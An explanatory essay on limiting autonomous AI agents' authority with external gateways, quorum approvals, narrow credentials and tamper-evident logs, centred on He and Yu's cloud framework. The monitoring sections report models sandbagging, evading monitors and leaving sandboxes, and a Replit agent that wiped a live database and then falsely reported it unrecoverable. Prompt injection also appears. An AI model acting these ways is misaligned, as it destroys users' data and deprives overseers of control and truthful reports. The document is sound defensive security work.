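# Bounding the authority of autonomous agents without trusting their internal reasoning

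## What it means to bound authority without trusting reasoning

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Organisations connect such agents to cloud servers, payment systems and code repositories, where a bad choice can delete a database or send a payment before anyone reviews it. Bounding an agent's authority from outside means deciding what it may do using checks that work equally well whether the agent is right, mistaken or lying. The methods come mostly from computer security, which has dealt with untrusted programs for half a century. A separate line of work tries to make the model itself trustworthy or to read its intentions from the reasoning it writes down.

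An agent that manages a company's cloud account asks to delete a server, explains that the server appears unused, and sends a valid password with the request. The explanation may be true. Or the agent may be mistaken because it looked at a quiet weekend's traffic and missed that the server is the standby for a live database. Someone may have planted the claim in a support ticket that the agent read, or the agent may want the server deleted for another reason and have invented a plausible explanation. The explanation would read the same in every case, so the company can't tell from it which case it is in.

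Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), separate authenticating a requester, which means verifying who it is, from authorising it, which means granting it access. A valid password only authenticates the requester, and nobody doubted that the request came from the company's own agent. But in an ordinary cloud system, authorisation follows automatically, so if the agent's account may delete servers, the deletion goes through. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that this assumes a rational and trustworthy caller, whereas an agent can produce a syntactically valid command with disastrous effects.

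They answer that a system need not trust the agent's reasoning if the authority to act can come only from "explicit proof, independent approval, and bounded issuance". They use "proof" to mean a structured record, not a mathematical proof. For the server, the record would contain the machine's identity, its traffic, its owner, what depends on it, and the policies on destructive actions. Separate evaluators judge that record. If they approve, the system issues a credential that permits deleting only that server within a set time, perhaps after another traffic check.

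The agent's authority is bounded only if it has no way around the checks. If it can still delete servers with an old password, the record and the approvals don't constrain it. He and Yu therefore assume that every governed change passes through their checks and that nobody has compromised the components that perform them. They also don't claim that an approved action is correct. For example, if the data about the server were stale, the record would be in order but its facts would be wrong.

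The terms below recur throughout, and the server gives an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the server case |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The company |
| Authority | Everything the agent is able to bring about, directly or through other programs, with the access it has | Every server it could delete by any route |
| Effect | The change an action makes in the world | The server is gone |
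| Gateway | The component outside the agent's reach that checks each requested effect and alone can carry it out or release it | A service that holds the only working credentials for deletion |
| Rule | A condition, written in advance and checked by software, that a requested effect must meet | No deletion while the server carries traffic |
| Decision record | A structured file stating the requested effect, the facts and rules considered and the widest permission that may follow | Server, traffic, owner, policies, limit |
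| Machine-checked proof | A formal argument whose every step a small program can verify | A proof that no listed service depends on the server |
| Approver | A person or program, separate from the agent, whose consent an effect requires | The engineer who owns the server |
| Binding | The technical link that makes an approval or permission valid for one exact effect and no other | A signature over this server's identifier and this action |
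| Permission | A credential issued for stated actions, resources and a stated time | Delete this server, within five minutes |
| Commit point | The last moment at which an effect can still be withheld | Just before the cloud provider receives the command |
| Trusted components | The parts that must work correctly for the limit on the agent to hold | Gateway, traffic data, approver, credential issuer |

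Other papers use two of these words differently. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives access the principal, which here would be the agent's own account. The Justification Proof in He and Yu's paper is a decision record in the sense above.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under least privilege, the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle doesn't depend on assumptions about what the program intends. Three of their other principles are similar to He and Yu's conditions. Fail-safe defaults means denying access by default and requiring designers to justify each exception. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different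 people, so that, Saltzer and Schroeder write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the keys protect.

"Privilege" can mean either permission or authority, and the difference matters for agents. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define permission as what a program may do to objects it can reach directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice can read a file and passes copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. Likewise, an agent that has no permission to delete servers, but can edit the list that a nightly clean-up job works from, has authority to delete them, which a count of its permissions would miss.

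How a program receives access also affects how much it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command *cp* takes two file names and must run with all of the user's access to files, because the user might name any of them. With *cat*, the user's shell can open the two files and pass them to the program, which then needs no other access. In practice, Unix still gives *cat* all of the user's access.

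An agent that runs under a broad cloud account relies on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The agent names a server, and the command succeeds or fails according to what the account may do. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and proves the right to use it.

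*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how ambient authority can lead a program to do damage it was not written to do. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users ran a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the operators gave it permission to write files in SYSX. The same directory held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

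The obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, since users had good reasons to send output there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone created a new one. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, then found that some applications needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He attributes the problem to the compiler acting for both the user and the operator with no way to keep their authority separate. In a capability system, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

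An agent that reads email or web pages while holding its operator's credentials is in the compiler's position. It is also more exposed, because anyone who can get it to read their text can try to steer it, an attack known as prompt injection. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Even a perfect transcript of the compiler's reasoning would have shown it sending debugging output where the user asked, and a reader looking for bad intent would have found none.

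Capabilities are not enough on their own. A capability to delete one server stops the agent from deleting another, but somebody still has to check whether the first server is in use.

### The case for training the model and reading its reasoning

External rules have their own weakness, because someone has to think of them first. Suppose two agents each ask to delete an idle server, one to save money and the other because the disk holds logs of the agent's misconduct. Unless someone wrote a rule about logs, the two decision records look alike. A well-trained model would never make the second request, but if a model did, someone reading its reasoning might catch it.

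An agent's reasoning here means its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that models write this text mainly because it improves their performance, and that a second model can read it and flag what looks wrong. A monitor that checks only conclusions will approve a bad argument if its conclusion is acceptable.

OpenAI, the developer that has published the most on this, puts training first. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The training seems to have had some effect, since in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reported that month that OpenAI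 had also credited chain-of-thought monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

Monitoring can also be fast. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), OpenAI replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is the best evidence for the rival approach, but OpenAI ran the replay knowing what had happened. The system also reads tool calls and signals from inside the model, so the result doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

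### How far the written reasoning can be relied on

An agent's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind an action, and monitorable if a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues in its title for testing the two properties separately.

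The best-known experiment on faithfulness is Anthropic's from April 2025. The researchers put hints in test questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian survey of this research, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them. These models are old, and the test may be too harsh. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures.

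A 2025 paper by 40 researchers from several laboratories warned that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* (2026). In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study that made monitorability look better for a while. Researchers gave models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in it. Most models complied less than 10% of the time, which was reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning presumably cannot hide things in it.

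Results from Astra weakened that argument within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. OpenAI states that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and sometimes evades the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The company concludes that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought.

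OpenAI reported that the evasion appeared largely when testers told the model to evade, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. In a later study, which Inc. Russia summarised in November 2026, OpenAI found that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI also attributes part of the decline to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing costs, so the text may keep shrinking even if no model tries to deceive.

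In a simulation from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, one OpenAI model reviewed records of another's actions and missed 19% of those containing a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame cautions that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result, and cites other experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. Still, plausible reasoning may well have led the monitor to miss violations it would otherwise have flagged.

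### Reasons to refuse and reasons to grant

These findings are easier to reconcile once refusing and granting come apart. An agent's reasoning can be a ground for refusing a request or investigating it without ever being a ground for granting one. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, an earlier paper, build this into a formula:

$$E = E_{\text{policy}}(i, s, P) \wedge E_{\text{consistency}}(i, J, \hat{s})$$

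Here *i* is the requested action, *s* the true state of the system, *P* the policies, *J* the agent's justification and *ŝ* the state as the agent sees it. Each check returns 1 for pass or 0 for fail, and the sign between them means "and". The justification appears only in the second check, the consistency check. Even the most persuasive *J* can do no more than make that check return 1, which leaves the outcome to the policy check, while a bad *J* can make the outcome 0. In He and Yu's own benchmark, the policy check stopped 93% of unsafe requests and the consistency check caught the other 7%.

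The AISI figures show why the two checks must stay separate. Suppose a company keeps the monitor that sees only actions and adds a second that reads the reasoning and can add refusals but not remove them. A violation now gets through only if both monitors miss it, so on the same records the combined miss rate cannot exceed 19%, even if the reasoning easily misleads the second monitor. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 0.19 × 0.51, or about 10%, though two monitors built on the same model would probably miss many of the same violations. In the AISI test, a single monitor read everything and gave one verdict, so the reasoning could turn a refusal into a pass. Separate monitors produce more false alarms, since either can raise one.

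Bounding an agent's authority without trusting its reasoning keeps much of the benefit of the rival approach, which relies on the agent's reasoning and training. Reading the reasoning might still reveal that an agent wants to delete its logs, and training still reduces how many of its requests must be refused, but neither expands what the agent is allowed to do.

The first practical step is to place the check where the agent cannot bypass it, because rules and approvals limit nothing while another route stays open. The second is to define the requirement for each kind of effect, which includes the rules, the evidence that can satisfy them and, where the requirement is precise enough, a machine-checked proof. An approver whom the agent cannot speak for then consents to one exact effect, and the gateway issues a permission for only that effect, with a final check at the commit point. Testing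 comes last and covers the assembled system, because an agent needs only one gap between parts that work individually.

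## From proposal to action in one worked system

He and Yu's Distributed Trust Framework, published in May 2026, is a design for deciding whether an agent may change a company's cloud systems. Their prototype runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and handles deletions, privilege changes and changes to live configuration. He and Yu advise against using it for routine reads because they think the added delay and storage aren't justified there. One of their examples is the deletion of a single server, so a reader can follow one request from the agent's proposal to the final log entry.

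The framework builds on two designs from April 2026. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) replaces the agent's direct commands with proposals. Each proposal specifies an intended outcome, which a policy engine checks against the live system and the company's rules. An approved proposal becomes a contract *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), which fixes the action, the resources and the expiry time, and OpenKedge turns the contract into a temporary credential. *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, by the same authors, also hides the real names of machines from the model. The model receives a token such as Node-A7x and uses it in a request to terminate the server. Only software outside the agent can translate the token back into the server's real name, and that software also holds every credential that can be used to make changes.

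In both designs, one engine makes the decision. The framework adds several evaluators, a record of what they judged, and a credential that the system derives from that record.

### Writing the decision record

The agent's request first goes to a service that normalises it by resolving aliases, checking the format and converting tool-specific commands into a standard form. The service produces (TerminateInstance, *r*), where *r* is one specific server, whether the agent asks to remove "old-web-2" or gives the machine's identifier, so every later stage evaluates the same request.

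A second service reads the server's traffic, owner, protection tags and dependencies, along with any current incidents, from the company's own systems. Half of all requests need nine reads or fewer, and the service makes them in parallel. The agent doesn't supply these facts, though an agent that can edit ownership tags could still influence them.

In one OpenKedge simulation, an agent proposed terminating a server that it had inferred to be unused, although other services still depended on it. The policy engine found these dependencies in AWS Config, an inventory of cloud resources, and rejected the proposal, which it could not have done if the inventory had omitted them.

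The service then applies the rules. It loads a numbered version of the company's policies, assigns the request a risk class and works out the widest permission that could follow. The output is the decision record, or Justification Proof:

$$JP = (M, S, \Pi, R, B)$$

| Field | Content | For the server |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The requested change | Terminate server *r* |
| *S* | The facts | Dependencies, traffic, owner, protection tags, incidents |
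| *Π* | The rules that apply | The policy on destructive actions |
| *R* | The assessment of risk and admissibility | High risk, for example |
| *B* | The boundary, or widest permission | Terminate *r* within five minutes, if it has no active traffic |

None of the five fields holds the agent's explanation. The boundary, *B* = (*μ*, *ρ*, *τ*, *Ω*), specifies the action, the resources, the time window and the obligations. An obligation is a condition that must still hold when the action happens. Here the condition is that there is no traffic, which may have changed since the service gathered the facts.

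The framework treats the agent's identity as information for the decision and attaches no authority to it. OpenKedge was less strict. One of its sample rules forbids an agent from changing a business's operating status if the owner changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score, a running measure of its performance, is below 0.8. The rule doesn't stop an agent with a score of 0.8 from reversing a decision the owner made a minute ago. It therefore relies on trust in the agent, and a good track record is weak evidence about an agent that may be behaving well only until it has something to gain.

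### Collecting verdicts and counting them

The prototype sends the record to seven evaluators. Two check policy, two check dependencies, one assesses risk, one simulates the change and one passes questions to a person. Each returns a signed verdict with its objections and a hash of the record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes, so a verdict on one record can't pass as a verdict on another.

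A coordinator then applies the quorum rule. Let *A*⁺ be the set of evaluators that approve and *A*⁻ the set that reject, with *k* the number of approvals required and *r*₋ the number of rejections that blocks a request:

$$q = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if an evaluator with a veto rejects, or } |A^-| \ge r_- \\ \text{approve} & \text{if neither is true and } |A^+| \ge k \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

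The prototype requires three approvals from at least two classes for low-risk changes, and four from at least three classes for high-risk ones. He and Yu give no value for the rejection threshold, so the 2 used below is invented.

Suppose the server is the standby for a live database. Both policy evaluators, the risk evaluator and the simulation evaluator approve the deletion. One dependency evaluator detects that the database copies its data to this server and rejects the deletion. The other dependency evaluator and the human channel abstain. The result is four approvals, one rejection and two abstentions.

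Without a veto, the coordinator approves the request, because one rejection is below the threshold of two and four approvals from three classes meet the high-risk quorum. The standby is lost even though one evaluator found the fact that should have stopped the request. If that evaluator has a veto, the first line of the formula applies and the coordinator rejects the request, however many others approve. A rejection threshold of one would have had the same effect.

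In the prototype, the dependency evaluators and the human channel can veto only changes to protected resources. They may therefore be able to veto a change to the standby only if someone has tagged it as protected, and a team that has forgotten what a server is for may well have forgotten to tag it.

Abstentions count for neither side and don't reduce the quorum. If the simulation evaluator had also abstained, the three remaining approvals would have been too few and the request would have gone to a person. Separately from the formula, the coordinator checks whether the approvals cover enough classes. Four approvals from the two policy and two dependency evaluators would satisfy *k* = 4 but cover only two classes, too few for a high-risk change.

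All seven evaluators read the same record, so a factual error in it can mislead all of them. He and Yu acknowledge that evaluators with shared blind spots protect less than their number suggests. They also allow different quorum rules in an emergency, but a request still needs a record, a narrow credential, a log entry and a later review.

### Issuing the credential and deleting the server

After approval, a service called the execution broker issues the credential, or Execution Identity (*EI*). One condition governs what it may issue:

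$$\text{Scope}(EI) \preceq B$$

The sign means "no broader than" and applies to each part of the boundary. The credential may cover only actions and resources inside *B*, its time window must fit inside the approved one, and its obligations must be at least as strict. If *B* allows access to server *r* for five minutes, a three-minute credential for *r* within that window would satisfy it, but a credential that also covered another server would not, even if that server were idle.

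On AWS, the broker obtains a temporary session and attaches a policy that restricts it. According to AWS's documentation, the session gets only the permissions that both the policy and the underlying role allow. Because the policy can't add permissions, the role must be able to delete any server that the framework might ever approve for deletion. This moves the broad authority from the agent to the broker, which is an improvement because the broker runs fixed code and doesn't read support tickets. But He and Yu disclaim resilience only to the "total compromise" of the evaluators, broker and log together, and an attacker who controlled the broker alone could presumably do most of the same damage.

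The time limit also depends on the broker. The median credential lasts 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies, but AWS's temporary sessions last at least 15 minutes, so the broker has to enforce the shorter limits itself. Unless the attached policy also contains a time condition, which He and Yu don't describe, AWS would accept a leaked five-minute credential for ten minutes after it should have expired. The credential would still permit only the deletion of *r*, but in those ten minutes the live database could fail and its traffic could move to *r*.

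Just before the deletion, the broker checks the traffic again and compares the actual command with the credential. If the action, resource, time and obligations all match, it forwards the command to AWS. If the server has begun receiving traffic, the broker refuses, even though the approval is only minutes old.

The log then has to connect the deletion to the decision behind it. He and Yu define each log record as ten linked items:

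$$EC = (I, C, P, JP, A, \Gamma, D, EI, X, O)$$

The framework logs ten items: the request, the facts, the policies, the decision record, the verdicts, the voting requirements, the result of the vote, the credential, the attempted command and its outcome. An ordinary cloud log would show that somebody deleted *r* and when. From these items, an auditor can also see that a dependency evaluator objected and that the quorum rule overrode the objection, then recount the votes from the stored verdicts. The framework logs refusals in the same way. He and Yu treat a missing entry as a failure of authorisation, which is stricter than the usual view of logs as a debugging aid.

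### The test on 10,000 requests

He and Yu tested the prototype in a simulated cloud with 10,000 synthetic requests, divided into 50 runs of 200. The requests included 3,500 deletions, 4,500 configuration changes and 2,000 emergency actions, and 2,400 of the 10,000 were unsafe. Of the unsafe requests, 900 lacked information about dependencies, 650 had stale data, 350 targeted protected resources, 300 were attempts to exceed an approval already granted, and 200 involved malformed output from an evaluator.

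They ran the same requests through two simpler systems. One gave the agent standing credentials (permanent, with broad access) and kept ordinary logs. The other checked each request against the rules first but still used standing credentials to carry it out.

| Measure | Framework | Rule check with standing credentials | Standing credentials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
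| Attempts to exceed an approval refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Resources open to change per approval, mean | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

The framework took 58.3 milliseconds per decision on average and 171.3 at the 99th percentile. Of the mean, the evaluators accounted for 24.3 milliseconds, fact-gathering and the record for 18.5, the credential for 12.4 and the vote count for 3.1. That delay is minor when the action is deleting a server. These times don't include human review, which takes minutes, and He and Yu don't report how many requests the framework escalated.

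The 100% result shows that the code follows its rules, but not that those rules are right, because He and Yu injected faults that their design anticipates. The unsafe requests exercised the framework's checks for stale records and malformed verdicts, its veto for protected resources and its broker, which compares each command with its credential. He and Yu themselves warn against reading the result as "open-world semantic correctness".

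A harder test would have included requests whose facts were fresh and looked complete but were false. Software can detect a failed dependency lookup, but if the dependency map looks complete and omits the standby, software cannot detect the omission from the record. Another useful test would have been a harmful request that every rule allowed.

He and Yu also do not report how many of the 7,600 safe requests the framework approved. This matters because a system that refused everything would also have stopped 100% of the unsafe ones. They do state that the framework successfully processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they do not break down the verdicts.

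The 86% for the rule check is harder to interpret. He and Yu attribute the 336 unsafe requests the rule check let through to stale data or missing dependency information. But the unsafe set includes the 300 attempts to exceed an approval, and they report that it refused none of those, so stale or missing data can account for only 36 of the failures. Unless they scored the 300 attempts separately, the rules themselves did rather well, and about nine-tenths of the failures came from letting an approved agent keep broad credentials.

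The figure of 450 resources counts what a credential can change directly, which is permission in Miller and Shapiro's sense, not authority. A configuration file that a thousand servers read counts as one resource, but an agent permitted to change only that file can still bring down all of them.

He and Yu also removed parts of the framework to see what each contributed. When a single evaluator could approve a request, 61 of the 200 cases with malformed output would have gone through. Without the narrow credential, the system went back to using standing credentials, and all 300 attempts to exceed an approval became possible. Without the linked log, the share of decisions that auditors could reconstruct fell from 99.9% to 52.1%. That is lower than the share for the simple rule check, probably because a decision with more stages leaves more scattered logs to piece together.

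The evidence for the credential is the strongest of the three, because removing it left the system exposed to every attempt of the kind it is meant to stop. The evidence for voting is weaker. The 61 requests show that using several evaluators protects against a broken one, but He and Yu didn't test whether seven working evaluators judge a deletion better than one.

### What the guarantees assume

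He and Yu claim that every high-risk change admitted through the framework has a decision record, an approval, a credential within the approved boundary and a log entry that auditors can replay. The claim depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | If it fails for the server |
|---|---|---|
| A1, enforcement fidelity | The system that executes changes enforces the credential's limits on action, resource, time and obligations | An approval to delete *r* also works on another server |
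| A2, evidence integrity | Nobody can silently change or delete log entries | Someone can hide who approved the deletion |
| A3, consensus enforcement | The coordinator approves only when the verdicts meet the configured requirements | The deletion proceeds without a quorum |
| A4, proof correspondence | The stored record and facts match the request under evaluation | Auditors replay a different decision from the one that led to the deletion |

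He and Yu derive the claim from these in a short proof sketch, which no program has checked. The proof works because each stage accepts only what the previous stage produced. The coordinator requires a record, the broker requires an approval, and AWS requires a credential from the broker. For an engineer who wants the guarantee, most of the difficulty is in making A1 and A3 true. A1 ensures that the credential can't exceed its limits, and A3 ensures that no credential exists without a proper vote.

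As He and Yu acknowledge, none of the listed assumptions requires the facts to be correct or the rules to be sensible. The framework also does nothing to stop prompt injection inside the agent. In OpenKedge, He and Yu assume such attacks will succeed and rely on limiting the damage. They also list their reliance on hand-written rules as a limitation.

The framework requires every governed change to pass through it. It also needs a cloud platform that can enforce a permission as narrow as the one approved. If the platform can't, the broker has to add its own enforcement layer or refuse to issue a credential for that kind of change.

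### The evidence log and a discontinued database

For A2, He and Yu rely on Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), where they say the prototype stores its log. QLDB kept a permanent journal in which each block contained a hash of the previous one. According to AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*, QLDB was shut down on 31 July 2025, and services on that list are "completely removed". He and Yu described the prototype as a working deployment more than nine months after the shutdown.

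Nobody could have run the system in that form in May 2026. He and Yu may have finished their tests before the shutdown, or they may have moved to another database without updating the description. Less charitably, the description may never have matched what they ran. Very early tests seem somewhat unlikely because the framework builds on a protocol that they published only in April 2026, though they could have had a working version long before then.

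The doubt mainly affects the two results for the log, that 100% of records were complete and that auditors could reconstruct 99.9% of decisions. Anyone who wants to reproduce them would have to choose another store and show that it protects the entries equally well. The 58.3 milliseconds don't include writing to the log, and the votes and credentials don't need QLDB specifically. Still, an error this large in the description of the prototype is a reason to treat all its figures as unconfirmed until they are independently tested.

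The design itself can use a different store, and He and Yu don't insist on any one method of protecting the log. For OpenKedge they used Amazon's CloudWatch Logs and a PostgreSQL database. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu give a formula for linking the entries:

$$C_t = \langle i_t, J_t, E_t, a_t, H(c_t), H(C_{t-1}) \rangle$$

Entry *t* contains the request, the agent's justification, the verdict, the executed action, a hash of the facts and a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every later hash, so the altered log will look consistent. An auditor also needs a saved copy of the facts, because the hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't restore a lost one.

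Moving to an ordinary database makes such rewriting easier. AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* warns that Aurora, its suggested replacement, keeps no permanent, immutable record of changes, and that users with the right permissions can modify the audit tables. It recommends keeping those tables in a separate, secure database. A2 then depends on who has access to that database, and an agent that manages the company's cloud account might be able to get that access.

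*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims that logs are complete and tamper-proof. An auditor should check the signatures and the hash chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. For example, the company could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. Any later change to earlier entries would then produce a mismatch, which would reveal the tampering but not prevent it.

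To test whether the log is complete, the auditor also needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of commands to its cloud services, is a candidate, and He and Yu continuously compare it with the framework's entries. If CloudTrail shows a server deletion that the framework didn't log, either the framework lost the entry or someone deleted the server without going through the framework.

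## Making every action pass through the gateway

He and Yu's guarantee covers only changes that go through their framework. If an agent deletes a server by another route, comparing logs reveals the deletion only after it has happened. So before anyone writes rules or chooses approvers, somebody has to make the gateway the only route for such changes.

James Anderson described a component of this kind in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. His reference monitor stands between programs and the resources they use, and checks every access against the program's permissions. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must always be invoked, so no access can bypass it. It must be tamper-proof, so the programs it governs can't alter its code or its rules. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know whether it meets the other two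 requirements.

An agent can violate the second requirement without attacking anything. Many coding agents are allowed to edit the repository that holds a company's infrastructure settings. If the gateway's rules are in that repository, the agent can rewrite them during ordinary work.

The third requirement is hard to meet for a system like He and Yu's, because nobody will verify seven evaluators, an inventory of the whole cloud and a policy engine. But the part that holds the deletion credential can be small, if it uses the credential only with a valid approval for the specific request. A mistake in the larger parts may still cause it to allow a harmful action, but it won't allow one that never went through approval.

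### Where a check can sit

Engineers can put a check in at least six places, and each gives access to different information.

| Place | What a check there can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing, since it is only text for the model | Any action the model takes regardless |
| The agent's own process | Each tool call with its arguments, and the conversation before it | Programs the agent starts, and changes the agent makes to the check |
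| A separate gateway | The full request, the approvals, and facts from other systems | Any action that reaches the service another way |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections attempted | What the action means to the business |
| The network | Destination, protocol and volume, including traffic from programs the agent started | The content of encrypted traffic, and misuse of a permitted destination |
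| The service itself | The real object and every request for it, by any route | The agent's task, and whether anyone approved this request |

Prompts can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation, built after the July attack, of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls). But if the model originally compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave one run in a thousand, and companies run agents many thousands of times. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock accordingly uses prompts to express intent but never to enforce a boundary.

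In July 2025, a user building an application on the coding platform Replit repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, according to UT Austin's course slides *Authorization you build*. On the ninth day, the agent ran a destructive command against the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the same credential gave access to both the test and live databases.

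A check inside the agent's process at least runs as code. It can distinguish reads from updates and limit the arguments of a tool call. But an agent that can change its own process can skip any approval step there, and the check covers only the calls it was written to intercept. The UT Austin slides give the example of an unattended program that publishes grades through a university's course system. The program's request isn't a tool call, so the harness's permission rules don't apply to it. The operating system can contain the program but can't check whether the grades are correct.

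The service is the only place in the table that every route has to reach. A cloud provider receives every deletion command, whoever sends it, and can reject those from the wrong account. But it identifies callers mostly by their credentials, so it can't distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one if both use the same key.

These strengths suggest that the gateway should decide whether to allow each action, because it has the request, the approvals and the facts together. The operating system should stop the agent from reading the gateway's keys, the network should block the agent's traffic to anywhere but the gateway, and the service should accept deletions only from the gateway's account. Silverlock wants the harness and the network to enforce policy separately, so that a request that exploits a bug in one must still pass the other. But his two layers share a policy and a record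 of the task's state, so a wrong rule in that policy would affect both.

### Closing the other routes

Engineers start with an effect, such as the deletion of a server, and trace the routes that could lead to it. Someone could send a command to the cloud provider or click a button in its web console. A deployment pipeline could remove any machine missing from a configuration file, or a nightly clean-up job could delete the machines on its list. For each route, the engineers ask who can trigger it and who can edit what it reads. They then have to close the route or put it behind the gateway. If the company decides to tolerate a route, they should record it as part of the agent's authority.

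The next step is to remove the agent's credentials. Agents often inherit the account of the employee who started them. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a panel in October that he would not give an agent his own privileges. The gateway holds the credentials instead, and issues narrow, short-lived permissions only where the agent needs direct access.

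A worked example shows why the old keys have to go first. Suppose the gateway has approved the deletion of server *r* and issued a permission that lasts five minutes. The agent works in a directory where an engineer once saved a configuration file. The file contains an administrator's key that never expires and can delete any of the company's 450 servers, including *r*. Let *G* be the set of servers the agent can delete with the gateway's permission and *K* the set it can delete with the key it found. Its authority to delete is the union of the two:

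$$A = G \cup K$$

Here *G* contains one server and *K* contains 450, so *A* contains 450. If the gateway had refused the request, *G* would be empty and *A* would still contain 450. The gateway's decision makes no difference to what the agent can do, and its log would show no violation, because a deletion made with the administrator's key doesn't pass through the gateway.

Deleting the file would help only if it were the only copy. Keys also end up in logs, backups and the agent's earlier sessions, so the engineer should revoke the key at the provider, which makes every copy useless. *A* then shrinks to *r*. Now suppose the agent can still edit the list for the nightly clean-up job, which is allowed to delete any of 60 test servers. If *r* is not one of them, the agent has authority over 61 servers but holds a permission for only one. A search for stray keys would not have revealed its authority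 over the other 60.

The place where the keys are kept also needs protection. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds a second key that never reaches the model. A stolen credential doesn't work without this key, but that helps only if programs the agent runs can't read the harness's memory or files. An agent that can execute arbitrary code on the same machine, under the same user account, probably can read them, which is a good reason to run the gateway on a different machine.

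The safe default is to block all outgoing network traffic and then permit only the connections the task requires. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this for outside partners who test its models' hacking skills. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's interface, and the access keys for that interface should stay outside the environment. The partner should verify the configuration before every evaluation. A business agent would also need a connection to the gateway. Any further destination is a potential risk, because a permitted service that can forward requests gives the agent a route to wherever it forwards them.

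Finally, the system has to block every action when the gateway is down, or "fail closed". If actions went through unchecked during an outage, an agent could regain all its old authority by crashing the gateway, even by accident, since a flood of retries might crash it. Silverlock applies the rule to partial failures too, so a missing acknowledgment from any one enforcement point blocks the action.

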